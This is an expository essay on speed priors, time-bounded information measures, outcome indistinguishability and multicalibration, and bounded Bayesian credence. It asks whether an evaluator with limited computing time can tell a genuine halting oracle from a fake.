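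A genuine oracle's first million answers still get some probability, because they form a finite string. Schmidhuber points out that FAST prints the beginning of every sequence, including uncomputable ones, but only in the sense that a list of all finite strings contains every such beginning. The hypothesis that the box will be right forever gets zero probability, but so does every infinite sequence, because printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps. Zero probability therefore no longer distinguishes the oracle from a pocket calculator that never makes a mistake.

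Under a speed prior, the probability of $n$ right answers falls like a power of $n$ for the calculator but exponentially for the oracle. The probability that the universal prior gave the oracle's answers depended on a short program that contains the number of halting candidates and runs until they have all halted. A speed prior penalizes that program for its running time, which no computable function bounds, so a plain table with one bit per answer ends up with more weight. By the second half of Barzdin's lemma, no program with a computable time limit does fundamentally better than the table, because the number of bits it needs also grows in proportion to the number of answers.

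An evaluator that leaves out the oracle therefore loses almost nothing under the universal prior but a lot under a speed prior. This loss is hard to avoid, because an evaluator with an ordinary computer couldn't work out what the oracle hypothesis predicts even if it gave that hypothesis a high credence.

### How well speed priors predict

The dominance argument for the universal prior also works for $S_{Kt}$, with an extra term for time. If a 100-bit program produces $n$ bits in $n^3$ steps, $S_{Kt}$ assigns those bits a probability of at least $2^{-100}/n^3$, so its total loss is at most $100 + 3\log_2 n$ bits. For a million bits, this bound is about 160 bits, compared with 100 for the universal prior.

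Filan and colleagues extend this to random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. They compare the expected loss $L$ of a predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ with the expected loss $L^*$ of one that knows the true probabilities:

$$L - L^* \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L^* D_n}$$

Here $D_n$ grows only as fast as $\log n$, so the extra loss per prediction tends to zero. For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove a logarithmic limit only when the source is deterministic. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, counting length twice makes the penalty about two bits per toss instead of one, so their proof gives no useful limit. They suspect the stronger result is false for his prior.

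Both priors are computable, which the universal prior isn't, but an evaluator with limited time will find little comfort in the cost of approximating them:

| Task | $S_{Kt}$ | Schmidhuber's Speed Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of length $n$ | Doubly exponential time | Exponential time |
| A sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Exponential time | Polynomial time |
| Polynomial time for every string? | Impossible | Impossible |

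These are upper limits except in the last row, which follows from Putnam's construction. If a program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time, the sequence built to contradict its predictions could also be computed in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}$ would then have to make at most a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence, yet it makes an error every time.

Fixing limits in advance can yield a usable predictor. Filan and colleagues describe an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time but covers only sources within a time limit chosen at the start. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) likewise replaces the full Speed Prior with a finite version, because running every program for every length of time is impractical.

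### Is slowness a reason for disbelief?

There are two arguments for the penalty. The practical one is that a hypothesis cannot guide an evaluator who can't work out what it predicts, so credence assigned to it is wasted. This supports a cut-off at the evaluator's own time limit, but not a penalty that grows with computing time below that limit. If the evaluator can run $2^{30}$ steps, it can use a hypothesis that takes $2^{30}$ steps just as well as one that takes $2^{20}$, and the practical argument gives no reason to think the faster one is a thousand times more probable.

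Schmidhuber bases his argument on how the world might be computed. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with large but limited resources. This programmer would sensibly use FAST, which computes each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor. FAST runs in phases, and an observer inside one of these universes doesn't know which phase it has reached. Later phases use more resources, so the observer should think them less likely. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this with the files on a personal computer, most of which took microseconds to compute and very few of which took days.

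If the world came about in this way, a hypothesis's slowness would be evidence against it. But the world need not be quick to simulate, and few people have a settled view about how much computing time is available to whatever computes it, if anything does. In an earlier paper, *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber himself assumed that the Great Programmer does not worry about computing time.

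Without a reason to think that hypotheses that take longer to compute are less likely to be true, penalizing them confuses how hard a hypothesis is to use with how likely it is to be false. The equations of fluid flow may describe the atmosphere correctly even though nobody can use them to forecast the weather on a given day next year. A forecaster sensibly uses seasonal averages instead, but doesn't conclude that the equations are wrong. A computer a million times faster would make the equations more useful but no more likely to be true.

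A commenter in the forum thread *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* also noticed that a penalty on time would heavily favour low-fidelity simulations. A program that computes distant galaxies only roughly, and fills in details when somebody looks, may be longer than one that applies the same laws everywhere, but it is far faster. A strong enough time penalty would therefore give the rough simulation more credence. The commenter wasn't sure whether this counted against the prior. I think it does for anyone who doesn't already believe that the universe is a simulation run with limited computing power.

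### The quantum computing test

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) drew three predictions from the assumption that the program computing our universe is sampled from the Speed Prior. The first is that the universe has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it has so far. The second is that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, follow a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could discover. The third is that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require exponentially growing resources.

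The third prediction is based on how long quantum systems take to simulate. A general state of $n$ qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, takes $2^n$ numbers to describe. For 300 qubits that is about $10^{90}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If there is no shortcut, an ordinary computer would take vastly longer to simulate a world that contains a quantum computer of that size than one that doesn't. In the later lecture, Schmidhuber narrowed the prediction to universal machines that break codes. He allowed that machines for simulating quantum systems, and "adiabatic" ones, which change a system slowly towards the answer, may work well.

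Experiments have provided some evidence against the prediction, but no one has yet built the large machines it concerns. In late 2024, Google researchers reported that on their 105-qubit Willow chip, the error rate of a stored qubit roughly halved each time they enlarged the error-correcting code, an effect that large machines depend on. In 2025, Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated that breaking the widely used 2,048-bit RSA code would take just under a million noisy qubits, nearly ten thousand times as many as Willow has.

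Even a working code-breaking machine would not refute the Speed Prior outright, for the same reason that right answers don't prove a box is an oracle. The best known ordinary methods would factor a 2,048-bit number in very roughly $2^{112}$ steps, so a program simulating the universe could use them to produce the same result with a penalty of about 112 bits. The penalty might be much smaller, because a program that simulates the whole laboratory has already computed the two primes that the testers multiplied together and could copy them into the machine's output.

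The prediction also depends on which computer is used to measure running time. Filan and colleagues assume that their reference machine can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, but no known method lets an ordinary computer simulate a quantum one that efficiently. If the reference machine were itself a quantum computer, large-scale quantum computation would carry no special penalty, and the prediction would no longer follow.

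### The time it takes to find a hypothesis

Levin complexity accounts for the time needed to run a program, but not the time to find it. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 100-bit seed into a million bits. If the generator's program is 1,000 bits long and runs for $2^{30}$ steps, the Levin complexity of the output is at most about 1,130. A speed prior therefore gives high credence to the right continuation once enough of the string is known. But an evaluator has to find the seed among $2^{100}$ candidates to calculate that credence. The polynomial time in the table above includes this search only as a constant factor, which can be as large as $2^{2l}$ for an $l$-bit program.

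Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures of information that take the search into account. They consider a random source $X$ and all the probabilistic models that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within a time limit $T$. Among these they pick the model $P^*$ that minimises

$$l(P) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using the model. For the best model, they call the first term *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

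The seed matters because of the average over $X$. The model has to do well across all possible seeds, so it can't have the right one written into it. Finzi and colleagues prove that a good generator's output has nearly the maximum entropy for polynomial-time observers, and almost no epiplexity. In the example, the million bits have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy, although their ordinary entropy is 100 and their Levin complexity is about 1,130.

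Limited time can also give an observer more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited time could just apply the rules, but one with less time does better to learn how the shapes that emerge behave, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid. The best model for the observer with less time can be longer than the program that produced the data, though it is hard to prove how much longer. Finzi and colleagues prove a modest bound. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Their proof doesn't identify an example. In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because searching all programs is infeasible.

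These measures describe data, and the paper doesn't propose them as credences, but they illustrate a hard limit on running time rather than a gradual penalty. A program that finishes within the limit $T$ isn't penalized for its running time. A program that needs twice the limit is as useless as one that needs 3^^^3 steps or an oracle, and whatever only such programs could predict counts as noise.

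The cut-off depends on what information the observer has as well as on its speed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a deterministic program that simulates financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has a great deal to learn from them, but one that is also given the simulator's code may have almost nothing left to learn. The pseudorandom generator is a more extreme case, because anyone with the seed can predict all million bits in about a second.

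## When is an evaluator well calibrated if only efficient tests count?

An evaluator that can't compute a halting oracle's answers can instead use forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from those answers. Such forecasts always exist, and they need to be only moderately more complex than the tests, however hard the answers are to compute. This is the strongest result in the area in favour of treating uncomputable and intractable hypotheses alike.

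### A simple stand-in for any function

The result comes from Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. It concerns a finite set of questions, a probability distribution over them, and a function $g$ that gives each question a number between 0 and 1. For the sealed box, $g(x)$ can be 1 if the box prints "halts" for program $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. We then choose a class of tests, which are also functions from questions to numbers between 0 and 1, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The theorem guarantees a function $h$ for which every test $f$ in the class satisfies

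$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)h(x)]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a question drawn from the distribution. If $f$ picks out a group of programs, for example, the forecasts of $h$ for that group add up to nearly the right number of halting programs.

The function $h$ combines at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests from the class. If the tests are circuits (fixed networks of logic gates) with up to $s$ gates, $h$ needs roughly $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates. This number doesn't depend on $g$, so it is the same whether the box is a genuine oracle, a program that takes $2^{1000}$ steps per answer, or a table of coin-toss results.

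Strictly speaking, $g$ is computable, like any finite list of answers. The theorem gives a separate $h$ for each program length, and there may be no program that produces them all.

### How the proof works

One of the two proofs builds $h$ by correcting its mistakes one at a time, a method that researchers in machine learning call boosting:

1. Start with $h(x) = 0$ for every question.
2. Look for a test $f$ in the class, or the negative of one, for which $\mathbb{E}[f(x)(g(x)-h(x))]$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. If there isn't one, stop.
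3. Otherwise, add $\varepsilon f$ to $h$. If this pushes any value below 0 or above 1, move it back to the nearest limit.
4. Go back to step 2.

If the procedure stops, $h$ passes every test in the class. It has to stop because each correction brings $h$ closer to $g$. The mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]$ falls in step 3 by at least

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)] - \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] \;>\; 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$$

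Moving values back to the limits never increases the error, because $g$ lies between 0 and 1. The error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections, which is 100 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01. Trevisan and colleagues limit a running total instead, which takes a longer calculation but gives the same bound.

The finished $h$ may differ greatly from $g$. Suppose half the programs halt and no efficient test gives any clue which ones. Then $h$ can be 1/2 for every program, an error of 1/2 each time. It passes because no efficient test can distinguish the programs for which it is too high from those for which it is too low. Even so, an efficient forecaster can't do much better. For yes-or-no functions, Trevisan and colleagues prove that no function in the test class has an average error much below half that of $h$.

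The evaluator may still not have time to find $h$, even if $h$ would satisfy every efficient test. It can get examples of $g$ by asking the box questions, but step 2 requires a search through all the tests, and the number of circuits grows exponentially with their size.

### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turns the same idea into a standard for judging forecasts. It deals with events that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient will survive cancer for five years. Nobody can check a forecast of 70 per cent by repeating such an event.

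Their definition of outcome indistinguishability compares real pairs, each made up of a case and its actual outcome, with simulated pairs, in which the outcome is instead a toss of a coin whose bias equals the predictor's forecast for that case. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test in the class distinguishes real pairs from simulated ones with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. Gopalan and Hu's account of calibration also compares real outcomes with simulated ones, but its tests receive only the forecast and the outcome. Tests of outcome indistinguishability also receive the case, so they can check particular groups of cases.

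Suppose that half the programs given to a box are short and half are long, that 80 per cent of the short ones and 40 per cent of the long ones halt, and that length is the only feature of a program efficient tests can use. An evaluator who forecasts 60 per cent for every program is calibrated, because 60 per cent of all the programs halt. But a test can still distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecast, by accepting a program and its outcome when the program is short and the outcome is "halts". It accepts 40 per cent of real pairs (half of 80 per cent) and 30 per cent of simulated pairs (half of 60 per cent), so it has an advantage of 0.1.

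With a tolerance of 0.01, boosting would raise the forecast for short programs and lower the forecast for long ones by one percentage point at a time, stopping at 78 and 42 per cent respectively. The remaining error of two points affects half the cases, which gives the test an advantage of exactly 0.01. The same tolerance allows larger errors in smaller groups, and any forecast at all for a group that contains only 1 per cent of the cases.

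Forecasts of exactly 80 and 40 per cent would pass every efficient test in this example, and no test would have any advantage against them. Yet no program has an 80 per cent chance of halting, since each one either halts or runs for ever. The 80 per cent describes the uncertainty that remains after a forecaster has used everything that efficient tests can detect.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board could receive only patients' files and outcomes, or it could learn more about the predictor. They distinguish four levels of access, and the size of the predictor needed to pass depends heavily on the level:

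| Level | What a test receives | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The case and an outcome | About $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for that case | About $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Oracle access | Also forecasts for up to $q$ other cases of its choice | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | Also the predictor's full code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

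Here $s$ is the size of the tests and $d$ is the number of bits that describe a case. In the last row, the tests can be larger when the predictor's code is longer, because they have to read that code.

The lower two levels correspond closely to standards that researchers developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. A predictor is *multiaccurate* if its average forecast within each group in some collection roughly matches the frequency of the event in that group, which corresponds to passing tests with no access. It is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group, which corresponds to passing tests with sample access. The groups are about as easy to recognise as the tests are to run.

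For example, suppose an evaluator forecasts 100 per cent for half of the short programs and 60 per cent for the other half, but 80 per cent of the programs in each half halt. Suppose also that no efficient test can distinguish the halves using the programs alone. The average forecast for short programs is correct, so tests with no access detect no error. A test with sample access can accept when the forecast is 60 per cent and the program halts. It then accepts 20 per cent of real pairs and 15 per cent of simulated ones.

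| Forecast for short programs | Forecast for long programs | Calibrated overall? | Multiaccurate? | Multicalibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 100% for half, 60% for half | 40% | No | Yes | No |
| 80% | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why oracle access costs so much

With oracle access, a test can query the predictor about other cases. Boosting still works, but each correction adds a test that makes up to $q$ queries to the current predictor, so the new circuit contains up to $q$ copies of the old one. If each test makes ten queries and there are 100 corrections, the final circuit contains about $10^{100}$ copies of the initial predictor. With code access, the tests also grow with the predictor, and the size bound becomes doubly exponential. These bounds still don't depend on how hard the real outcomes are to compute, but nobody could build predictors of that size.

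Dwork and colleagues give evidence that much of this computation is unavoidable. They use the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all joined to each other. All known methods slow down rapidly as the cliques get larger. But someone who can count triangles can easily count cliques of four points by counting the triangles among each point's neighbours, adding up the results, and dividing by four, because each clique has been counted once from each of its points.

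Now suppose that some cases are about triangles, others about cliques of four points, and so on. One test can check an outcome about four-point cliques by querying the predictor about triangles, and another can check five-point cliques by querying it about four-point ones. Each test is fast because the predictor does most of the computation. But a predictor that passes them all must be able to count the largest cliques. (The full proof also has to correct for a predictor that is right only most of the time.) If clique counting is as hard as researchers believe, no fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$ bounds the time such a predictor needs.

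A second result requires only that efficient algorithms, even randomized ones, can't solve every problem in PSPACE. Then, for some real sources, no efficient predictor passes certain collections of efficient tests with oracle access if the tolerance shrinks as the cases get longer. These tests resemble the verifier in an interactive proof, which uses a prover's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones.

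Simple forecasts can therefore replace any source if the tester only compares outcomes. If the tester can also query the forecaster, the forecaster may have to do some of the hard computation itself.

### Can simple forecasts survive larger tests?

The stand-in $h$ is usually larger than the tests it has to pass. Trevisan and colleagues showed that it can't always be smaller. For any size $s$, there is a function $g$ that no circuit of size $s$ predicts appreciably better than chance but that a somewhat larger circuit computes exactly. A test that computes $g$ would distinguish $g$ from every $h$ of size $s$.

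Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, get round this by letting the size of $h$ depend on $g$, and call the result a supersimulator. Suppose $h$ has size $s$, and we try it against all tests of size up to $s^{100}$. If one succeeds, we add it to $h$, which makes $h$ much larger, and then try even larger tests. Each successful test reduces the mean squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2$, so this can happen at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. So $h$ eventually reaches a size at which it passes every test that is polynomially larger than itself.

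However, that size might be very large. For questions of $n$ bits and a tolerance of 0.1, Dwork and Tankala put it somewhere between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$, so an evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time can't assume that its own budget is one of the sizes that work.

### Outcomes with more than two values

Taylor's constructive halting oracle prints a number of steps rather than "halts", and most forecasts outside this subject also concern quantities. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended outcome indistinguishability to outcomes that can take many values, or any value in a continuous range.

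A predictor can give a full probability distribution for such an outcome, or only some of its statistics, such as the mean and variance. In the second case there is no single distribution from which to draw simulated outcomes, so the definition for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't apply directly. The paper studies several definitions for both kinds of predictor and gives algorithms for learning predictors that satisfy them. These definitions are still connected to multicalibration, but the connection is subtler than for yes-or-no outcomes.

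### How many samples separate two sources?

The tests so far receive one case at a time, while a real tester can collect many. If efficient tests have an advantage of at most $\delta$ on one sample, a standard argument shows that their advantage on $k$ independent samples is at most $k\delta$. The actual advantage is often far smaller than this bound.

For a tester with unlimited time, the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is a better measure. It is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The number of samples needed for a substantial advantage is 1 divided by this quantity, up to a constant factor.

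*Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2025) proves a version for testers with limited time. It replaces each source with a stand-in that efficient tests can't distinguish from it. The number of samples an efficient tester needs is then 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the two stand-ins, again up to a constant factor.

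The stand-ins are constructed using a multicalibrated predictor of which source a sample came from. The predictor sorts the possible samples into about $1/\varepsilon$ groups. Each stand-in puts the same share of samples into each group as its original source does, but within a group the two stand-ins are identical, so only a sample's group can help tell them apart.

This lets the tester simply apply Bayes' rule to the groups. Suppose there are two groups. The first source puts half its samples in each, and the second puts 60 per cent in group 1 and 40 per cent in group 2. Each sample from group 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the second source by 1.2, and each sample from group 2 multiplies them by 0.8. If seven out of ten samples come from group 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8.

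The squared Hellinger distance here is about 0.005, so the tester needs roughly 200 samples. The advantage on a single sample is 0.1, so the simpler bound would have allowed near-certainty after ten samples. The Hellinger distance limits the advantage from ten samples to about 0.32.

The procedure needs a larger circuit than the tests that the stand-ins have to pass. The proof by Marcussen and colleagues allows a factor of about $k/\varepsilon^6$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the size of those tests. Dwork and Tankala reduce this to $k/\varepsilon^2$ by requiring only that the predictor be multiaccurate and calibrated overall. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor per sample falls from a trillion to ten thousand.

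If no efficient test separates the original sources at all, as with a good pseudorandom generator and true randomness, both can have the same stand-in. The distance is then zero, and no feasible number of samples is enough to tell the sources apart. If no efficient test separates a genuine oracle from a fake on random questions, the evaluator's odds would stay almost fixed however long the testing went on. This applies only to independent samples, not to a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers.

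### Good forecasts from a false hypothesis

All these guarantees depend on how the tester draws the cases. Suppose the questions are random 1,000-bit programs. Any particular program then has a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so a forecaster can be completely wrong about program $A$, the one that exposed the proof-searching fake, without any noticeable effect on its results. A tester who always asks about $A$ is using a different distribution. The simulation theorem also provides a simple forecaster for that distribution, one with the right answer about $A$ written into it. But a forecaster that passed for every possible distribution would have to be nearly right about every program, and the theorem doesn't promise that. (A later section looks at testers who choose their questions to exploit this.)

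They also depend on what information the tests receive. Dwork and colleagues note that a person's genome identifies them almost uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. Forecasts that pass every efficient test on genomes might fail once the tests also receive bank records. Similarly, forecasts of a box's answers might fail once the testers record how long each answer takes. When this happens, the evaluator can continue boosting from its existing forecasts instead of starting again, and the limit on the total reduction in squared error still applies.

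Even when the tests cover the right cases and information, passing them doesn't show that the model behind the forecasts is true. Dwork and colleagues accept that their method can produce a model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect. They also describe an older theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests of a long series of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster who knew the real probabilities would probably pass such a test, whatever those probabilities were, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can pass it too.

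If no test in the class separates two hypotheses, the evaluator can use the same forecasts for both. Suppose $h$ passes every test with tolerance $\varepsilon$ when the box is a genuine oracle, and the tests have an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ between the genuine oracle and a fake. Then $h$ passes with tolerance $2\varepsilon$ when the box is the fake. In the example with short and long programs, the evaluator can forecast 80 and 40 per cent whether it thinks the fake is 1,000 times more probable than the genuine oracle or equally probable. These forecasts don't depend on its credences, and their success gives it no reason to change those credences. The credences would still matter for questions outside the class of tests, such as whether someone will ever refute Goldbach's conjecture.

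## If two hypotheses cannot be told apart, should they get equal credence?

The same forecasts can serve an evaluator whatever odds it gives a genuine oracle against a fake, so their success doesn't show which credences it should hold. Goertzel's reply to Dai's story points towards a simple answer, that hypotheses a finite mind can't distinguish deserve the same probability. Spelled out, the argument is:

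1. No test that the evaluator can afford distinguishes a genuine oracle from a fake one with more than a negligible advantage.
2. A difference that the evaluator can't compute gives it no reason to favour either hypothesis.
3. The evaluator has no other reason to favour either.
4. An evaluator with no reason to favour either of two hypotheses should give them equal credence.
5. So the evaluator should give the genuine oracle and the fake equal credence.

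The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Whether premise 1 is true is a question for complexity theory. Premise 2 depends on what we can reasonably require of a reasoner with limited time. The most serious objections concern premises 3 and 4.

### A string that may have a seed

The argument looks strongest when the evaluator knows exactly how the two hypotheses arise. For example, a fair coin decides how a machine will produce a 1,000-bit string. If the coin lands heads, the machine tosses 1,000 more coins and writes down the results. If it lands tails, the machine picks a random 128-bit seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it to 1,000 bits. The evaluator sees the string and knows the generator's program, but doesn't see the coin or the seed.

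A reasoner with unlimited time runs the generator on all $2^{128}$ seeds. If none of them gives the string $x$, its credence that the machine stretched a seed drops to 0. If one does, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{stretched}\mid x)}{P(\text{random}\mid x)} = \frac{1/2}{1/2}\times\frac{2^{-128}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{872}$$

If no two seeds give the same string, these odds are about $3\times10^{262}$ to 1. The probability that coin tosses produce a string that has a seed is only $2^{-872}$, so this reasoner is practically never wrong.

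A bounded evaluator that tries a billion seeds a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all. It could try $2^{40}$ of them in about 18 minutes. If none of those produces the string, its credence that the string has a seed falls from one half by only about $2^{-90}$.

That credence is calibrated, because over many rounds half the strings come from seeds. If the generator is good, it is also calibrated within any group of strings that an efficient test can pick out, unless the group is extremely small. Suppose efficient tests have an advantage of at most $10^{-9}$ and one of them accepts 1 per cent of all strings. The share of accepted strings that come from seeds then differs from one half by at most one in 40 million.

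The bounded evaluator still loses one bit on every string, while the unlimited evaluator loses almost nothing. Yet the two have the same information, since the string and the generator's program together determine whether any seed produces the string. The bounded evaluator's uncertainty is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that follows from what it knows but would take too long to work out.

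### When do such pairs exist?

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a popular candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Johan Håstad and three colleagues, including Impagliazzo and Levin, proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. *The program is still there* (2026) uses this theorem to get a generator whose output length is the square of its seed length. A 128-bit seed would give 16,384 bits, far more than the example needs, but the theorem covers only what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no guarantee for 128-bit seeds in particular.

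No one has proved that one-way functions exist. If P equals NP, they don't, and the evaluator can find the seed one bit at a time. It first asks whether any seed starting with 0 gives the string. This is an NP question, so a fast method for NP problems would answer it. The evaluator can find the whole seed, if there is one, with about 128 such questions.

*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) concludes that if no one-way functions exist, every efficient source can be predicted efficiently, even if P and NP differ. The paper uses the universal prior with a time limit, where $M^T(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer running on random bits begins its output with $x$ within $T$ steps. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can estimate $M^T(x)$ as accurately as required for nearly all strings from any source that runs within the time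 limit.

The algorithm looks for inputs that make the computer print $x$. If $M^T(x)$ is $2^{-k}$, a random batch of $2^k$ inputs probably contains one, and a much smaller batch probably doesn't. To find one in a batch, the algorithm has to reverse an easily computed function, which is feasible on typical inputs if no function is one-way. The size of the smallest batch in which it succeeds usually gives $M^T(x)$ to within a factor of 8.

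This would let a bounded evaluator separate the two sources in the example. Suppose the generator's program is 200 bits long. A stretched string then has a probability of at least $2^{-328}$ under $M^T$, because the random input could be that program followed by the right seed. At most $2^{328}$ strings can have a probability that high, so the chance that a truly random 1,000-bit string is one of them is at most $2^{-672}$. The evaluator's credence would move close to 0 or 1, as the unlimited reasoner's does.

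Impagliazzo and Levin omitted the details of the proof. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied them 33 years later and worked out what the algorithm can learn. The predictor starts with no information about the source. If the source starts from a secret of $s$ bits, the predictor comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities on all but a fraction $\delta$ of its forecasts, after a number of observations proportional to $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$. For a 128-bit secret with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, that is 128,000 times some constant. The proof reuses the dominance inequality, which also holds between the time-limited prior and every source that runs within the limit.

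"Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a world where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. He considered it the worst possibility because it has neither fast algorithms nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" because weather forecasts there would be extremely precise.

The connection also holds in the other direction. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can be universal, even if it sees polynomially many observations and may make errors of a fixed size. The paper proves a similar result for predicting quantum systems, based on "one-way puzzles" that a quantum computer can efficiently generate along with their solutions but can't efficiently solve. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass linked one-way functions to data compression in *On One-way Functions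 and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). They showed that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard, for typical strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit.

An evaluator doesn't need to know whether one-way functions exist to predict well. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) constructs a list of efficient predictors without assuming anything about them. If some efficient predictor can forecast a source of bits to within any fixed error, so can one on the list.

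All these results concern sources that take little compute to run. They don't cover a genuine oracle, or a fake that takes $2^{1000}$ steps to answer a question, so testers might still be unable to tell what is in the sealed box, even in Learnabilica. Premise 1 doesn't need one-way functions in that case, because the crude fake with a limit of $N$ bits fools every tester limited to $N$ steps. One-way functions matter because they would let a deceiver with an ordinary laptop fool testers in a similar way.

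### What does a bounded evaluator owe?

Textbook Bayesian agents are logically omniscient, meaning they give probability 1 to every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent would immediately know whether the string has a seed. It would also know which programs Peano arithmetic proves to halt, so it could decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), Hacking considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires this person to work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Hacking instead requires coherent credences only across the possibilities that a person hasn't yet ruled out. The evaluator with the 1,000-bit string has ruled out neither "it has a seed" nor "it has no seed", so it can coherently give each a probability of one half.

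The statistician I. J. Good allowed credences to change through thought alone, and called them dynamic probabilities. For example, a chess player's credence that a position is winning changes as the player thinks, although the position stays the same. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman applied the probability axioms only to a limited set of sentences and to the logical connections that the reasoner can establish. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that a reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than the world, and so can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it.

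Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute between two philosophers, Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad, over whether a reasoner's limits should lower the standard of rationality. Carr defends ideal norms. She points out that people who relax them excuse poor memory but not implicit bias or delusional reasoning, and argues that only convention separates the two groups. Thorstad replies that we can draw the line at a reasoner's cognitive architecture, the capacities that stay fixed over time. He accepts that what is rational then varies between reasoners. On this view, two evaluators with different computers could rationally assign different credences to the same hypothesis about a string, one a credence of one half and the other a credence near 1.

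Lopez-Wild proposes a standard between these two, which ignores limits of time and memory but never requires anything that no algorithm can do. The three positions differ on how to treat the intractable and the uncomputable:

| Limits that excuse a reasoner | Excused for not finding the seed? | Excused for not solving the halting problem? |
|---|---|---|
| None (Carr's ideal norms) | No | No |
| What no algorithm can compute (Lopez-Wild) | No | Yes |
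| What this reasoner cannot compute (Thorstad) | Yes | Yes |

Only the bottom row fully supports premise 2. It also seems to be the right row to use for an evaluator with a fixed amount of time. Lopez-Wild's standard is useful for finding general laws of belief, but an evaluator with a minute to answer can neither search $2^{128}$ seeds nor solve the halting problem.

The principle that evaluators aren't required to do what they can't compute only excuses an evaluator from moving its credence towards 0 or 1. It doesn't determine the starting credence, since it would equally excuse an evaluator that started at one in six and stayed there.

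Because the two hypotheses support the same predictions, someone who only wants forecasts loses nothing whether they split credence evenly or a thousand to one. The matching predictions are therefore not a reason to prefer an even split.

### Unchanged odds need not be even

The evaluator's credence of one half in the string example came from the fair coin. Suppose the machine rolls a die instead, and uses the generator only if it rolls a six. There is still no efficient test that can separate the sources, but the calibrated credence is now one in six. An evaluator that answered "one half" because it couldn't tell the sources apart would find that only about 17 per cent of the strings came from the generator. It could detect this error from a record of how often the machine used the generator, without any difficult computation.

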